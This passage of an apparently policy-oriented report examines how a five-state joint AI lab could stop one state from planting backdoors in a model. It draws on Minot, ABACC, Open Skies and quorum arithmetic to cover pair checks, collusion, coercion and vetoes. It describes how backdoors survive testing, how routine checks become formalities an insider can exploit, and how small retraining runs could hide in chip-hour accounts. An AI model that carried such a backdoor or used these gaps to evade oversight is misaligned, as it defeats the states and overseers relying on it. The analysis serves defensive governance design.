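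Leeson's losses would have come out even if nobody had checked, because covering them took more and more cash and he was bound to run out eventually. Unlike those losses, a backdoor needs nothing more after training, so it could stay hidden in the model for as long as the five states used it.

### Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot, in North Dakota, to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Staff at Minot first removed the nuclear warheads. A B-52 bomber then carried twelve missiles at a time, six on a pylon under each wing.

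The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan. Minot's munitions squadron replaced one of the two pylons due to fly on 30 August with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry date. The squadron updated the movement plan but not its crews' daily work documents, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had removed the warheads from that pylon's missiles. In testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the Air Force's generals wrote that "an informal scheduling process subverted the formal scheduling process".

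Four groups then had to check what was in the missiles:

1. The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, had to check every missile inside before anyone did anything else. It did not do this properly and missed the warheads.
2. The convoy crew had to check the missiles before towing them away, and did not.
3. The crew chief had to check them before accepting them at the aircraft, and did not.
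4. The aircrew had to check every missile on both pylons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer inspected only one pylon, which was the one with the harmless missiles.

There were other chances to stop the flight. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate committee, described two of them at its hearing, and the Air Force's witness agreed his account was accurate. The munitions scheduling office let the pylon go without verifying its status. A deputy maintenance chief noticed an unexpected number on the pylon but did not tell a supervisor. In all, about 25 people failed to do something their duties required.

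Most of these lapses had become routine. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews at Minot had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer before the check was finished. The Defense Science Board found that some crews did not think "verify" meant that they had to look. Missiles with and without warheads look identical from the outside, so Minot had once put placards and orange cones around the ones without warheads, but by 2007 it marked them with only a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to check serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, although it still required this for the warheads of its land-based missiles.

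Inspectors missed this, and Minot usually did well in inspections. An Air Force review found that units knew the dates of some nuclear inspections up to 18 months ahead, so commanders could put forward their best people.

The first Air Force investigation blamed poor leadership and discipline among a small group at the two bases, whereas the Defense Science Board blamed more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear weapons across the military. The board's explanation fits the evidence better, because other crews the board spoke to were also confused about what they had to check. Retired General Larry Welch, who led the board's study, told the Senate committee that the military had also corrected earlier faults, but the corrections had not lasted.

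The bomber sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew came to unload it, followed the procedure and found the warheads. Until then, the weapons had gone without the extra guards that nuclear weapons on a flight line require, because nobody knew they were nuclear. A lab that reserves its strictest rules for its riskiest steps has the same weakness, because those rules don't protect a risky step that someone has filed as routine.

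Suppose the joint lab plans to release its seventh candidate model. The training team then replaces it with the ninth, which writes better code, and updates the release plan but not the evaluators' work list. The evaluators test the seventh and approve "the candidate". A's officer signs because the evaluators approved, E's officer signs because A's did, and the other three follow, so all five states approve a file that nobody tested.

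A sixth signature would not have helped, because the crews no longer had to look at the weapon. The Defense Science Board recommended restoring that check by bringing back the signed handovers with serial numbers. In the lab, each officer could calculate the file's fingerprint on their own state's equipment and compare it with the one in the evaluators' report.

Rivals might be less prone to this failure than the crews at Minot, who had no reason to distrust each other. A's officer is unlikely to take B's word for anything. But both officers might rely on the neutral party, E, and after fifty uneventful releases they might rely on habit. Nobody at Minot meant any harm, but an insider at the lab who did could find out which checks had become a formality and exploit them.

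### What a lab could count afterwards

After Minot, the Air Force checked and accounted for every nuclear weapon in its custody. It could do this because a trained crew can tell whether a missile contains a warhead. Barings' losses took longer to establish but also came to a definite figure.

If the joint lab came to suspect B's engineer, it could count its documents, checkpoints and log entries and compare the files' fingerprints, which might reveal a swapped file or an unapproved folder. But it could not count the backdoors in the model, because it has no list of the behaviours the model ought to have. Testing would not settle the matter either. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who did not know whom the model secretly favoured never found out by questioning it.

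This would leave the lab in much the same position as the NSA when the FBI asked about Walker. The agency could see that he had had access to a huge number of keys, but it could not tell from his file what he had copied. It concluded that the country had a serious problem if he was a spy. The lab would have to assume the worst about everything B's engineer could reach, and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the engineer had access. The five states would have to agree on the checkpoint's date, and B would have reason to argue for a late one. If the engineer had worked on the training data from the start, no checkpoint would be clean.

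## Mixed-nationality crews and inspection teams

Walker, Leeson and the crews at Minot could all assume that the people around them were on their side. States have sometimes removed that assumption by putting their own people on a crew or an inspection team with people from another state. NATO's dual keys did this for a single act. Other arrangements went further. Allied sailors shared a ship, and the two sides of a war named inspectors just after the fighting stopped. These arrangements differed in who picked the members, what each member could see and stop, and what happened when members disagreed.

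### Allies on one team

The nuclear two-person rule allows mixed-nationality teams. The U.S. Air Force's 2013 instruction let foreign nationals join two-person teams at allied bases where an American unit had custody of the weapons, provided the host country screened its own people for reliability under a programme equivalent to the American one. Foreign members had the same duty as Americans to stop a wrong act.

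However, the two members answered to different courts. An American who broke the rule committed an offence under American military law, which would not normally cover an ally's airman, so the Americans had to trust the ally to punish its own airman. Allies can reasonably rely on each other for this, but A and B probably could not. An equivalent screening programme would also give them little assurance, because each state screens for loyalty to itself.

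A larger trial began in June 1964, when the US Navy put a mixed crew on the destroyer USS Claude V. Ricketts for 18 months. The trial was meant to show that such crews could serve in the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO force through which allies would share control of nuclear weapons. The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, a page on a website for the ship's veterans, gives the US contingent as ten officers and 164 sailors. The rest of the crew of about 300 came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. Everyone worked in English, and both the captain and his second-in-command were American, so it was always clear who would settle a dispute.

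In July 1965, after five months in the Mediterranean, the captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, told reporters that he was more convinced than ever that mixed manning was militarily feasible, according to a newspaper report held by Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. He was not a neutral judge, but *In Common Cause* (2005), a history of the trial, also calls it a considerable success. The book does find long-term disadvantages in manning a ship this way, and NATO never created the force.

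The newspaper listed six nationalities aboard and left out the Turks. An American sailor recalled on The Big Nickel that he joined in February 1965 to replace "one of the Turks", so Turkey seems to have brought at least some of its men home partway through. The ship could keep sailing because any trained sailor could fill the gap. A joint lab could not replace staff this way if its rules required someone from B to sign off on each protected step and B recalled its staff.

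The trial tested whether sailors from friendly navies could run a ship together. As far as anyone knows, nobody aboard was trying to damage the ship, so the trial provides good evidence about language and morale but almost none about whether a mixed crew would catch sabotage.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and each was developing plants to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. According to a timeline by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, a Brazilian delegation visited an Argentine enrichment plant in 1987 and an Argentine delegation visited a Brazilian one in 1988. In 1991 the two countries founded ABACC, a joint agency that accounts for the nuclear material in both.

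Marco Marzo, a Brazilian ABACC officer, described the selection process in a mid-1990s talk printed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. The two governments propose inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country approves a list. At the time of the talk, the list had about 70 names, half from each country. ABACC's secretariat picks people from it for each inspection. A government can therefore influence who is available but does not choose who goes to a particular plant, which gives some of the protection that Clark and Wilson hoped to get from random assignment.

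Brazilians inspect only Argentine sites for ABACC, and Argentines only Brazilian ones. ABACC tries to send two people with different skills. An expert in nuclear accounting checks the books and measurements, and a specialist in that type of plant looks for undeclared changes to its design. According to ABACC's website, the plant's operator always accompanies them. Each inspection team is therefore of a single nationality and checks the work of plant staff from the other country.

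ABACC applies the same idea to its laboratories and its office. Each country's laboratories analyse samples taken in the other country. Each area of the agency's work has one officer from each country. When Marzo's Argentine counterpart planned a surprise visit to a Brazilian enrichment plant, he would tell Marzo only that it would happen within about four weeks. The plant, which was on a naval base, could keep the inspectors waiting for two hours at most.

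An operator once refused to give inspectors information they had asked for, and the inspectors reported that they could not reach a conclusion about the plant. ABACC's secretary general faxed the four members of the commission, one of them told his foreign minister, and the minister told the president, who ordered the people responsible to cooperate. ABACC received the information within a week. Marzo said the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, would have had to wait for a meeting of its board.

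The IAEA also inspects both countries and has to reach its own conclusions. Marzo complained that five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory with a few kilograms of uranium. The IAEA's inspectors insisted on bringing their own measuring instruments from Vienna to stay independent, but borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. In a joint lab, one state's staff would likewise be tempted to borrow another state's equipment for checking files whenever their own failed just before a deadline.

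Marzo worked for ABACC and was proud of it, so his account may be too favorable. But he was frank about ABACC's reliance on the governments' goodwill. He was sure they would let ABACC follow up a suspicious press report, though he could not name an article that gave it the right to, and he did not know what would happen if relations went bad. Still, the arrangement has lasted. ABACC has conducted more than 2,500 inspections, according to latin-america.jp, and ABACC (2026) reported training ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026.

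### Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 allowed both sides to replace troops and weapons one for one but not to add more. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check that they complied. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's forces had not fought in the war.

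*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how the commission worked and why it stopped. It had twenty inspection teams of four officers, two from the countries each side had nominated. Ten teams sat at ports, airfields and railway stations where troops and weapons could enter, five in each half of Korea. The other ten were mobile and were supposed to go wherever somebody reported a violation.

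In the North the teams saw almost nothing. They had to announce a check two hours ahead and could compare a train only with what North Korea had declared, without seeing the original documents. The results always matched the declarations exactly. In November 1953 a party of about thirty inspected a railway station at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, and found many boxes of apples. The South was more open at first, though the head of the Swedish delegation thought the UN Command's reports were careless. From April 1954 the teams faced similar limits there.

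The commission's members also blocked one another. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit an airfield near Sinuiju, because it had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how that was possible and refused to send anyone. Later they objected to a formal mistake in the request. When a team finally went, it inspected only the airfield, not the surrounding area, and found fighters but no crates. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's logbook to see when the fighters had arrived, and the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks then proposed a joint report saying that the aircraft had been there since the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign it, and the commission reported nothing.

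Poland and Czechoslovakia had half the commission's votes, and no one could break a tie. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would suspend inspections in the South, blaming northern violations and obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak members. The US State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* records that a week later the northern side agreed to withdraw the teams temporarily if the commission could still send out mobile teams. The UN Command refused, and all the teams left their posts within days. Dodis (2023), a Swiss research centre that publishes diplomatic documents, describes the commission's role since then as mere presence.

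The inspectors did face obstruction, but the UN Command had other reasons to want them gone. In January 1955 its commander had proposed abolishing the commission because it hampered his military activities. In June 1957, a year after the inspections ended, the command also dropped the limit on new weapons. The United States had by then announced that it would bring nuclear warheads to South Korea. Even Sweden and Switzerland favoured dissolving the commission, which they thought was useless. Jonsson concludes that the two sides followed the armistice only as far as it suited them.

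Still, the teams in Korea had a flaw that ABACC avoids. The accused side's allies had to agree before anyone could inspect, and again before the commission could report. Under ABACC, an Argentine pair can report on a Brazilian plant without any Brazilian's agreement. If A's and B's engineers investigated a suspicious checkpoint together and had to sign a single report, B's engineer could block the finding by refusing to sign. The lab could avoid this by letting each engineer report separately to all five states.

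### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. It entered into force in 2002, and its 34 members included the United States and Russia. *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* (Davis, 2021) reports that members had carried out more than 1,500 flights by 2020.

Under the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002), each state circulated a list of up to 400 people who might take part in observation flights. Other states had 30 days to reject anyone on the list, could still object later, and did not have to give a reason. If a joint lab copied this rule, state A could keep out a known intelligence officer from state B, but B could also reject whichever of A's engineers was best at finding backdoors.

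The observed state could examine the visitors' aircraft before takeoff. Up to ten inspectors had eight hours to check it with X-ray equipment and video probes while the visitors' escorts watched them, according to the treaty's annexes in NTI's *Open Skies*. The observed state could also insist on supplying its own aircraft instead. On flights in the visitors' aircraft, the observed state normally had two monitors and an interpreter aboard, plus another monitor for each station that controlled a camera or other sensor.

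After landing, both sides also watched the film being sealed in a container. When one state developed it, the other could send two officials to observe every step. If the crew had shot two original negatives, the state that had not supplied the aircraft chose which one to keep, so anyone who wanted to doctor the film would have had to doctor both.

The observed state could not declare any area off limits. It had four hours to accept the visitors' plan or propose changes. It could propose changes only because of the weather, the condition of an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules on routes and planning. If the two sides had not agreed after eight hours, the visitors could call off the flight without it counting against their annual quota. A state that prohibited a flight had to explain why in writing to every other member within seven days. A commission that worked by consensus dealt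 with larger disputes.

Most of the serious disputes were about where the aircraft could fly. From 2010 Russia banned flights along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognised as independent, and in 2012 Georgia closed its airspace to Russian observation flights. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres. In 2018 the dispute between Russia and Georgia prevented agreement on that year's quotas. Under the treaty, if members could not agree on a state's allocation within three weeks, the previous year's would stand, but no regular quota flights took place.

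The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* recounts that Russia then demanded a legally binding promise from the remaining members not to pass images of Russia to the Americans. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum, and Russia left in December 2021. B would have the same worry in a joint lab, because C's engineers could tell A whatever they learned from working with B's engineers. Even so, the procedures aboard the aircraft seem to have held up much better than relations between the governments.

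### How much of this would work for AI training

ABACC and Open Skies are the two cases that worked for years between states with reason to distrust each other. In both, staff checked objects they could count or measure, and followed a short procedure that both sides knew in advance. Each state underwent the same kind of inspection it carried out, and staff knew where to take disputes.

Soldiers and aircraft in Korea were easy to count, but that was not enough because the inspectors could not get near them. Inspectors in a joint lab could count files, chips and the hours each chip ran, but not what a model had learned. ABACC compares the nuclear material that one plant ships with what another receives, and a lab could similarly compare the chip-hours its cluster delivered with those its approved jobs used. A secret training run from scratch would leave a huge gap between the two figures.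 But retraining a checkpoint on a few thousand private examples might use so few chip-hours that inspectors could not distinguish it from crashed and restarted jobs.

The procedures would be harder to copy. An Open Skies visit normally lasted at most 96 hours from arrival to the end of the flight, and the treaty had set out the steps years before. ABACC has a manual for each category of installation. Even with these manuals, its inspectors spent 683 person-days at plants in 1995 and about 800 on preparation, reports and other work at headquarters. A training run can last months, and engineers change it as problems arise. The lab could set out steps in advance, as Open Skies did, for starting an approved run, copying a checkpoint or releasing the weights. It could not do this for research code, because most of the work is deciding what to write.

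Reciprocal exposure gave inspectors a personal reason to be thorough. Marzo said that the inspectors were proud to represent their countries and knew how bad it would be for their own country if the other built a bomb. But states can also reciprocate restrictions. After the United States limited Russian flights over Hawaii in 2017, Russia reduced the number of airfields that American aircraft could use. The joint lab would have one cluster and one model, so its members would be unequally exposed. If A is ahead in AI, its engineers will reveal more than they learn. The state that hosts the cluster can also send in its police. The lab could reduce the imbalance a little by having A's engineers review B's data filters and B's engineers review A's. All five states would depend on the model, which gives each a reason to inspect the others' work, but B would lose nothing by leaving its own backdoor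 in place.

The lab's rules could fairly easily include a procedure for disagreements. A signatory who refused to approve a step could have eight hours to resolve the disagreement with the other signatory, and then have to send written reasons to all five states. Deciding what happens in the meantime is harder, because a cluster that stands idle while five governments confer is very expensive, whereas a cancelled flight costs little. ABACC settled its dispute within a week because a president wanted the inspection to succeed. Taking a dispute to B's president would achieve nothing if that president had ordered the tampering.

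### Failures that nobody recorded

Nobody can work out from these 1,500 flights or 2,500 inspections how often paired staff miss a deliberate deception, because the records include only failures that people noticed, such as a withheld logbook or a closed border. If somebody had bribed an ABACC inspector to overlook missing uranium, or doctored both negatives from a flight, and nobody had found out, the records would be the same.

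South Africa's nuclear weapons program shows how much a government can hide. According to Marzo, the IAEA was checking whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material when the government announced that it had built and later dismantled nuclear weapons. Without that announcement, the weapons might never have been documented.

The cases are also skewed towards easy ones, because states tend to sign agreements about things they think they can check. Argentina and Brazil asked ABACC to account for uranium, which it can weigh and analyse. They did not ask it to certify that a plant's software contained no hidden instructions, a task more like checking for a backdoor.

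A joint lab could get better evidence by testing its own pairs. Staff from E, the neutral state, could plant harmless faults in datasets, code and checkpoints, then count how many the pairs caught and how many they missed. The results would cover only the kinds of fault that E's staff had thought of, and B's engineers might think of ones that are harder to catch.

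## How many states must sign, and the risks of collusion, coercion and veto

The joint lab has to count signatures by state, because B's government could order two of its engineers to approve the same backdoor. The protection depends on how many states sign and how many of them might be acting in bad faith.

### Deriving the quorum

A quorum is a rule that any m of n named parties must approve a step before it can proceed. Suppose n states have one signature each and f of them are acting in bad faith. The lab wants protection whether those f states sign something harmful or refuse to sign something harmless.

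- **Safety.** The bad-faith states must not be able to approve a harmful step by themselves. This holds if m is greater than f, because at least one signature must then come from a state acting in good faith.
- **Continuity.** The bad-faith states must not be able to stop the work by refusing to sign. The other n − f states have to reach the quorum without them, so m can be at most n − f.

Since m is a whole number, the safety condition requires m to be at least f + 1. Together, the two conditions are f + 1 ≤ m ≤ n − f. This is possible only if n is at least 2f + 1, which means the states acting in good faith must outnumber the rest.

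Two rivals alone cannot satisfy this condition. With n = 2 and f = 1, m would have to be greater than 1 and also at most 1. If one signature is enough, B can approve its own backdoor. If the rule requires both, B can stop the lab by withholding its signature. The dual keys on the Thor missiles gave each government the same veto, which was tolerable for a weapon that both hoped never to fire, but a lab has to work every day. Adding a third, independent state solves the problem, because the rule can then require signatures from any two of the three.

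The cryptographer Adi Shamir reached the same arithmetic in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which shows how to split a key into n pieces so that any k of them restore it. He suggested n = 2k − 1, so that the owner can still restore the key after losing k − 1 pieces, but a thief who holds another k − 1 cannot. He thought such schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse the group.

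For five independent states, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures the rule requires | Bad-faith states needed to approve a harmful step | Refusals needed to stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If the lab expects at most one of the five states to act in bad faith, it can require two, three or four signatures. If it expects up to two, only a requirement of three will work, and if it expects three, no requirement will. These limits assume that good-faith states recognise harmful steps, because a bad-faith state can obtain a signature by deceiving another state as well as by colluding with it.

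Some steps need a stricter rule. Suppose A, B and C approve the seventh candidate model for release, while B, D and E approve the ninth. Each file has three signatures, and B, which signed both, can arrange for different states to receive different models. To prevent this, any two quorums must have a good-faith state in common. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (Alpos and Cachin, 2020) gives the condition as n > 3f, where n is the number of states and f is the number that may cheat. Five states can meet this condition if at most one cheats, but only by requiring four signatures. The lab could solve the problem more easily by keeping a single register of approvals that all five states can read. D and E would then see that a different file had already been approved.

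### Counting blocs

The five states are not independent, though, because C is allied with A and D with B. Alpos and Cachin describe the same problem in computer networks, where a flaw in one operating system can bring down every machine that runs it. They replace the single number f with a list of the sets of parties that might fail together. For the lab, those sets would be A and C, B and D, and E alone.

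A rule can provide both safety and continuity only if no two sets on the list together include every member, a condition that *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* calls Q2. If two sets did include every member, one could refuse to sign in bad faith, leaving only the other to carry on. Continuity would then require letting the second set act alone, but that would also let it approve whatever it likes when it is the one cheating.

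The lab's list passes because the two alliances together leave out E. A quorum of three works because each alliance has only two signatures, too few to approve anything, and the other three states can continue without it.

However, the list passes only because E belongs to neither alliance. When the alliances disagree, which is the situation the rule exists for, they split two against two and E decides. B needs to win over only E, quite possibly the smallest state, for B, D and E to have the three signatures required to approve a backdoor. The lab is then effectively divided between two rivals, and no other quorum would give both safety and continuity, because these three states and the A–C alliance together make up the whole membership.

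Requiring four signatures would leave B, D and E one signature short, but either alliance could then halt the lab. Adding neutral states would help. With seven members, three of them neutral, and a quorum of four, B would have to win over two neutrals instead of one. The neutrals would have to be independent of one another, and each would need people who could judge the work, which may be harder to achieve.

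Weighted voting can give one state a veto even under majority rule. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project with mostly allied partners in which the United States has 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The other states together have only 48 percent, so nothing can pass without the United States. Forethought accepts this because it doubts that the United States would join on other terms, and B would presumably say the same about itself.

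### Collusion

The quorum arithmetic treats f as fixed, but a state can raise it by making offers to others. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59 percent when it took one of the ten rotating two-year seats on the UN Security Council. The increase was larger in years with important diplomatic events, and it closely tracked when the country joined and left the council. This is what one would expect to see if votes could be bought, though it does not prove that any were. E's vote ought to be worth more than a rotating member's one vote in fifteen, because it would settle every dispute between the two alliances.

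States can also trade approvals. A might want a labelling guide that favours its side of a border dispute, while B wants to add documents from a source it controls. Each approves the other's request, their allies follow, and E is outvoted four to one. Earlier precedents suggested that engineers from rival states would have little reason to collude, but that holds only when one of the rivals would be harmed, not when both can shift the harm to another state. Such deals are hard to police because bargaining is normal in any international body and ambassadors can link the two approvals informally.

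Individual signatories can make private bargains too. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, models this kind of bargain. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the worker money, and can hide it but cannot forge it. The worker will pay the supervisor up to that amount to keep quiet. The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much to hand over the evidence, or by arranging the worker's pay so that the evidence would cost the worker less.

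Suppose A's reviewer finds 250 suspicious documents in a dataset that B's engineer prepared, and the reviewer's silence is worth $1 million to B. The lab would have to offer the reviewer at least $1 million to report them. But B's intelligence service would be paying the bribe, and it can outbid any bonus scheme. The assumption about forgery also fails, because a reviewer who earns $1 million for finding poisoned documents has a reason to plant some.

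Tirole also assumed that the worker and supervisor would keep their bargain. No court enforces a bribe, so real conspirators mostly depend on knowing each other, and rotating the pairs makes it harder for them to build that familiarity. If A and B each have four engineers who can review training code, there are 16 possible pairs. With one randomly chosen pair a day, the same two people would meet about twice a month, which may be enough for an attack that only has to succeed once. Rotation also doesn't hinder a bargain between governments, since all four of B's engineers will carry it out.

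### Coercion of signatories

An unwilling signatory may have little choice but to help their government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers order telecommunications operators to maintain ways of handing over data, and generally forbids the operators to reveal the order. In either case, someone who warns foreign colleagues about a secret demand could be breaking the law at home.

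The lab could copy Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff from taking instructions from any government and obliges member states not to influence them. However, the penalties would be very unequal, because B can imprison an engineer whom the lab can only dismiss.

B might not have to threaten its engineers. Most will have parents, a pension or a flat in B, and will understand what is at risk. The lab could invite families to live near the site, but this would shift some of the leverage to the host state. B can also put pressure on citizens of other states. If an engineer from E has a sister in B, B has a hold over E's signature too, and E's government may not know.

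A duress code might help a little. This is a second password that appears to approve a step but blocks it and alerts the other states. But B could demand to know the code, or notice that the step never happened and work out who was responsible. The code would probably protect a signatory most against a criminal or a junior officer acting without authority, and least against a patient intelligence service.

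B can also recall its staff, as Turkey seems to have done with some of its sailors on the Ricketts. Under a quorum of three, the lab could continue without B's staff. But if D's staff left too, A, C and E would have to agree on everything, and E would go from having the deciding vote to having a veto.

### What the host state can do

The state that hosts the cluster controls physical access to it, a power that the quorum arithmetic leaves out. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can use such a power, although the products affected were an American company's.

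Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that an export control directive reached the company at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

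According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It also tested the reported technique and found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Allies got no exemption. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out in *Access is Not Safety* that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos only ten days after gaining it.

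On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If A hosted the joint lab, it could similarly readmit C's engineers after two weeks and keep B's out.

Lawyers doubt that the directive was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the underlying technology, so there is probably no export. But it treats access to the weights as probably a release of technology. Engineers at the joint lab would work directly with the weights, so A would have a better legal case against them than the United States had against Anthropic's customers.

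If such an order reached the joint lab on a Friday evening, A's staff could within hours be the only people left in the building with the weights. The rule would still require three states to sign, but A's staff would control every machine that enforces it. A could then take over all five signatures at once for any control that exists only on the site, and no choice of m would prevent this.

A founding treaty could give the lab and its staff legal immunity, which Anthropic did not have. It would make a takeover more politically damaging but would not physically prevent one, and under American law a later act of Congress can override a treaty. To deter the United States from seizing the project, Forethought proposes spreading the data centres among the founding members, with half in the United States, and giving every founder's leaders access to a kill switch. A kill switch can stop a cluster,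 but it can't erase a copy of the weights that the host has already made. If the lab were built in E, neither rival would control access to it, but E would have police power over it as well as the deciding vote.

### Refusing to sign as a bargaining move

A strategic veto is a refusal to sign that is used to bargain or delay, rather than to object to a fault in the work. The four powers that occupied Germany after the Second World War made such vetoes easy by requiring their commanders to act unanimously on the Allied Control Council, which was supposed to decide matters affecting Germany as a whole. When the commanders disagreed, each did as he thought best in his own zone.

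At Potsdam in the summer of 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to create central German departments for transport, finance and a few other fields. They had not invited France, whose representative blocked the departments in the Allied Control Council that autumn. France wanted the Ruhr and the Rhineland separated from Germany and opposed any central institutions running them before that was settled, however well the departments were designed. The Americans and British merged their zones economically in January 1947. In March 1948 the Soviet delegation walked out over Western plans for western Germany, and the council stopped governing.

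The Allied Control Council in occupied Germany required unanimity on every decision, so France could withhold agreement on the railways to bargain over the Rhineland. Deadlock was bearable because every commander still had a zone to run. In the joint lab, deadlock would be harder on some members than on others. If member B had a recent checkpoint and a large cluster at home, it could continue alone during a stoppage and hold out longer than member E, which had neither. Even without a checkpoint or cluster of its own, B would pay perhaps a fifth of the cost of the idle joint cluster and keep all of any concession it won.

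From the outside, such a veto looks the same as an honest refusal. B's officer may have declined to sign because the dataset looks poisoned, or because B wants a larger share of the chips.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

The lab could demand **written reasons** for a refusal to sign, as the Open Skies Treaty did when a state prohibited a flight. A state that keeps giving feeble reasons will eventually embarrass itself. But nobody can prove that a model contains no backdoor, so B can always write that it is not yet satisfied. Requiring reasons could also hurt honest signatories more than dishonest ones. If A's suspicion came from an agent inside B's intelligence service, A could not explain its refusal without exposing the agent. The lab might ask for less, such as the name of the file or test in dispute, so that a third state could examine it.

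Another option is a **deadline after which silence counts as consent**. The same four powers tried this in Austria. At first, Austrian laws needed the Allies' unanimous approval. A new agreement in June 1946 let ordinary laws take effect unless all four Allies objected within 31 days, so one power could no longer block them alone. Constitutional laws still needed written approval. This suited Austria because the Allies mostly wanted it to govern itself. In the lab, a deadline would let someone get changes through by submitting more than the reviewers could handle. If B's reviewers can properly examine ten code changes a day and A submits forty, thirty will go through unread. Silence should therefore count as consent only for changes that the lab can easily find and undo.

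**Neutral arbiters** could judge whether a refusal had any basis. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis, hears most cases in chambers of one Iranian, one American and one member from a third country. Richard Mosk, one of its first American judges, wrote in *The Role of Party-Appointed Arbitrators in International Arbitration* (1988) that the arbitrators each side appoints in American labour disputes often act as its advocates, but that international practice leans towards requiring independence. When party-appointed arbitrators act as advocates, the third member decides, as E would.

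The third member also attracts pressure. Iran tried to disqualify Nils Mangård, a Swedish judge on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, for an alleged lack of neutrality. *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982) concerned whether a state could do this by itself. Mangård stayed, and in 1984 two of the Iranian judges physically attacked him. The tribunal still went on to resolve thousands of claims. It helped that an outside authority could appoint a third-country member when the two sides could not agree, so neither side could keep the seat empty. The joint lab could go further and draw its arbiter by lot from an agreed panel after a dispute began, which would leave little time for bribes or threats. The arbiter would still have to understand the disputed work quickly, because a training run cannot wait as long as a compensation claim.

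The most useful remedy is probably to set different quorums for stopping and for proceeding. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a project run by the American government alone. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, and might then have an hour to justify it in writing. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The project would need a supermajority of its board to pass a checkpoint, such as the start of a run.

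Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could halt the work by claiming a safety concern, but expects the damage to be limited because a halt longer than an hour needs senior approval. This protection is weaker among rival states. If ten of B's staff were each allowed to call a one-hour halt every day, they could stop the lab for ten hours a day. The lab should therefore count halts by state, as it counts signatures, and extend a halt only if a state outside B's alliance agrees.

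The number of signatures needed to restart a run matters just as much, because if it were four, either alliance could turn a one-hour pause into a veto. Resuming a run that the states have already approved could take three. Four would make sense for releasing the weights, even though either alliance could then block the release. Nobody can take back a file that five governments have copied, while a delay usually means only that they keep using the previous model. Requiring four would also stop B, D and E from pushing a release through together, so B would have less to gain from bribing E.

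## Paired control of training data and data filters

The lab rarely releases weights, so it can ask four states to sign each release. Training data arrives constantly, in batches of millions of documents, so it needs a lighter rule. The lab could require signatures from two of three sides, counting A and C as one side, B and D as another, and E as the third, so that no side could approve or block a batch alone.

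### From staging to the training mix

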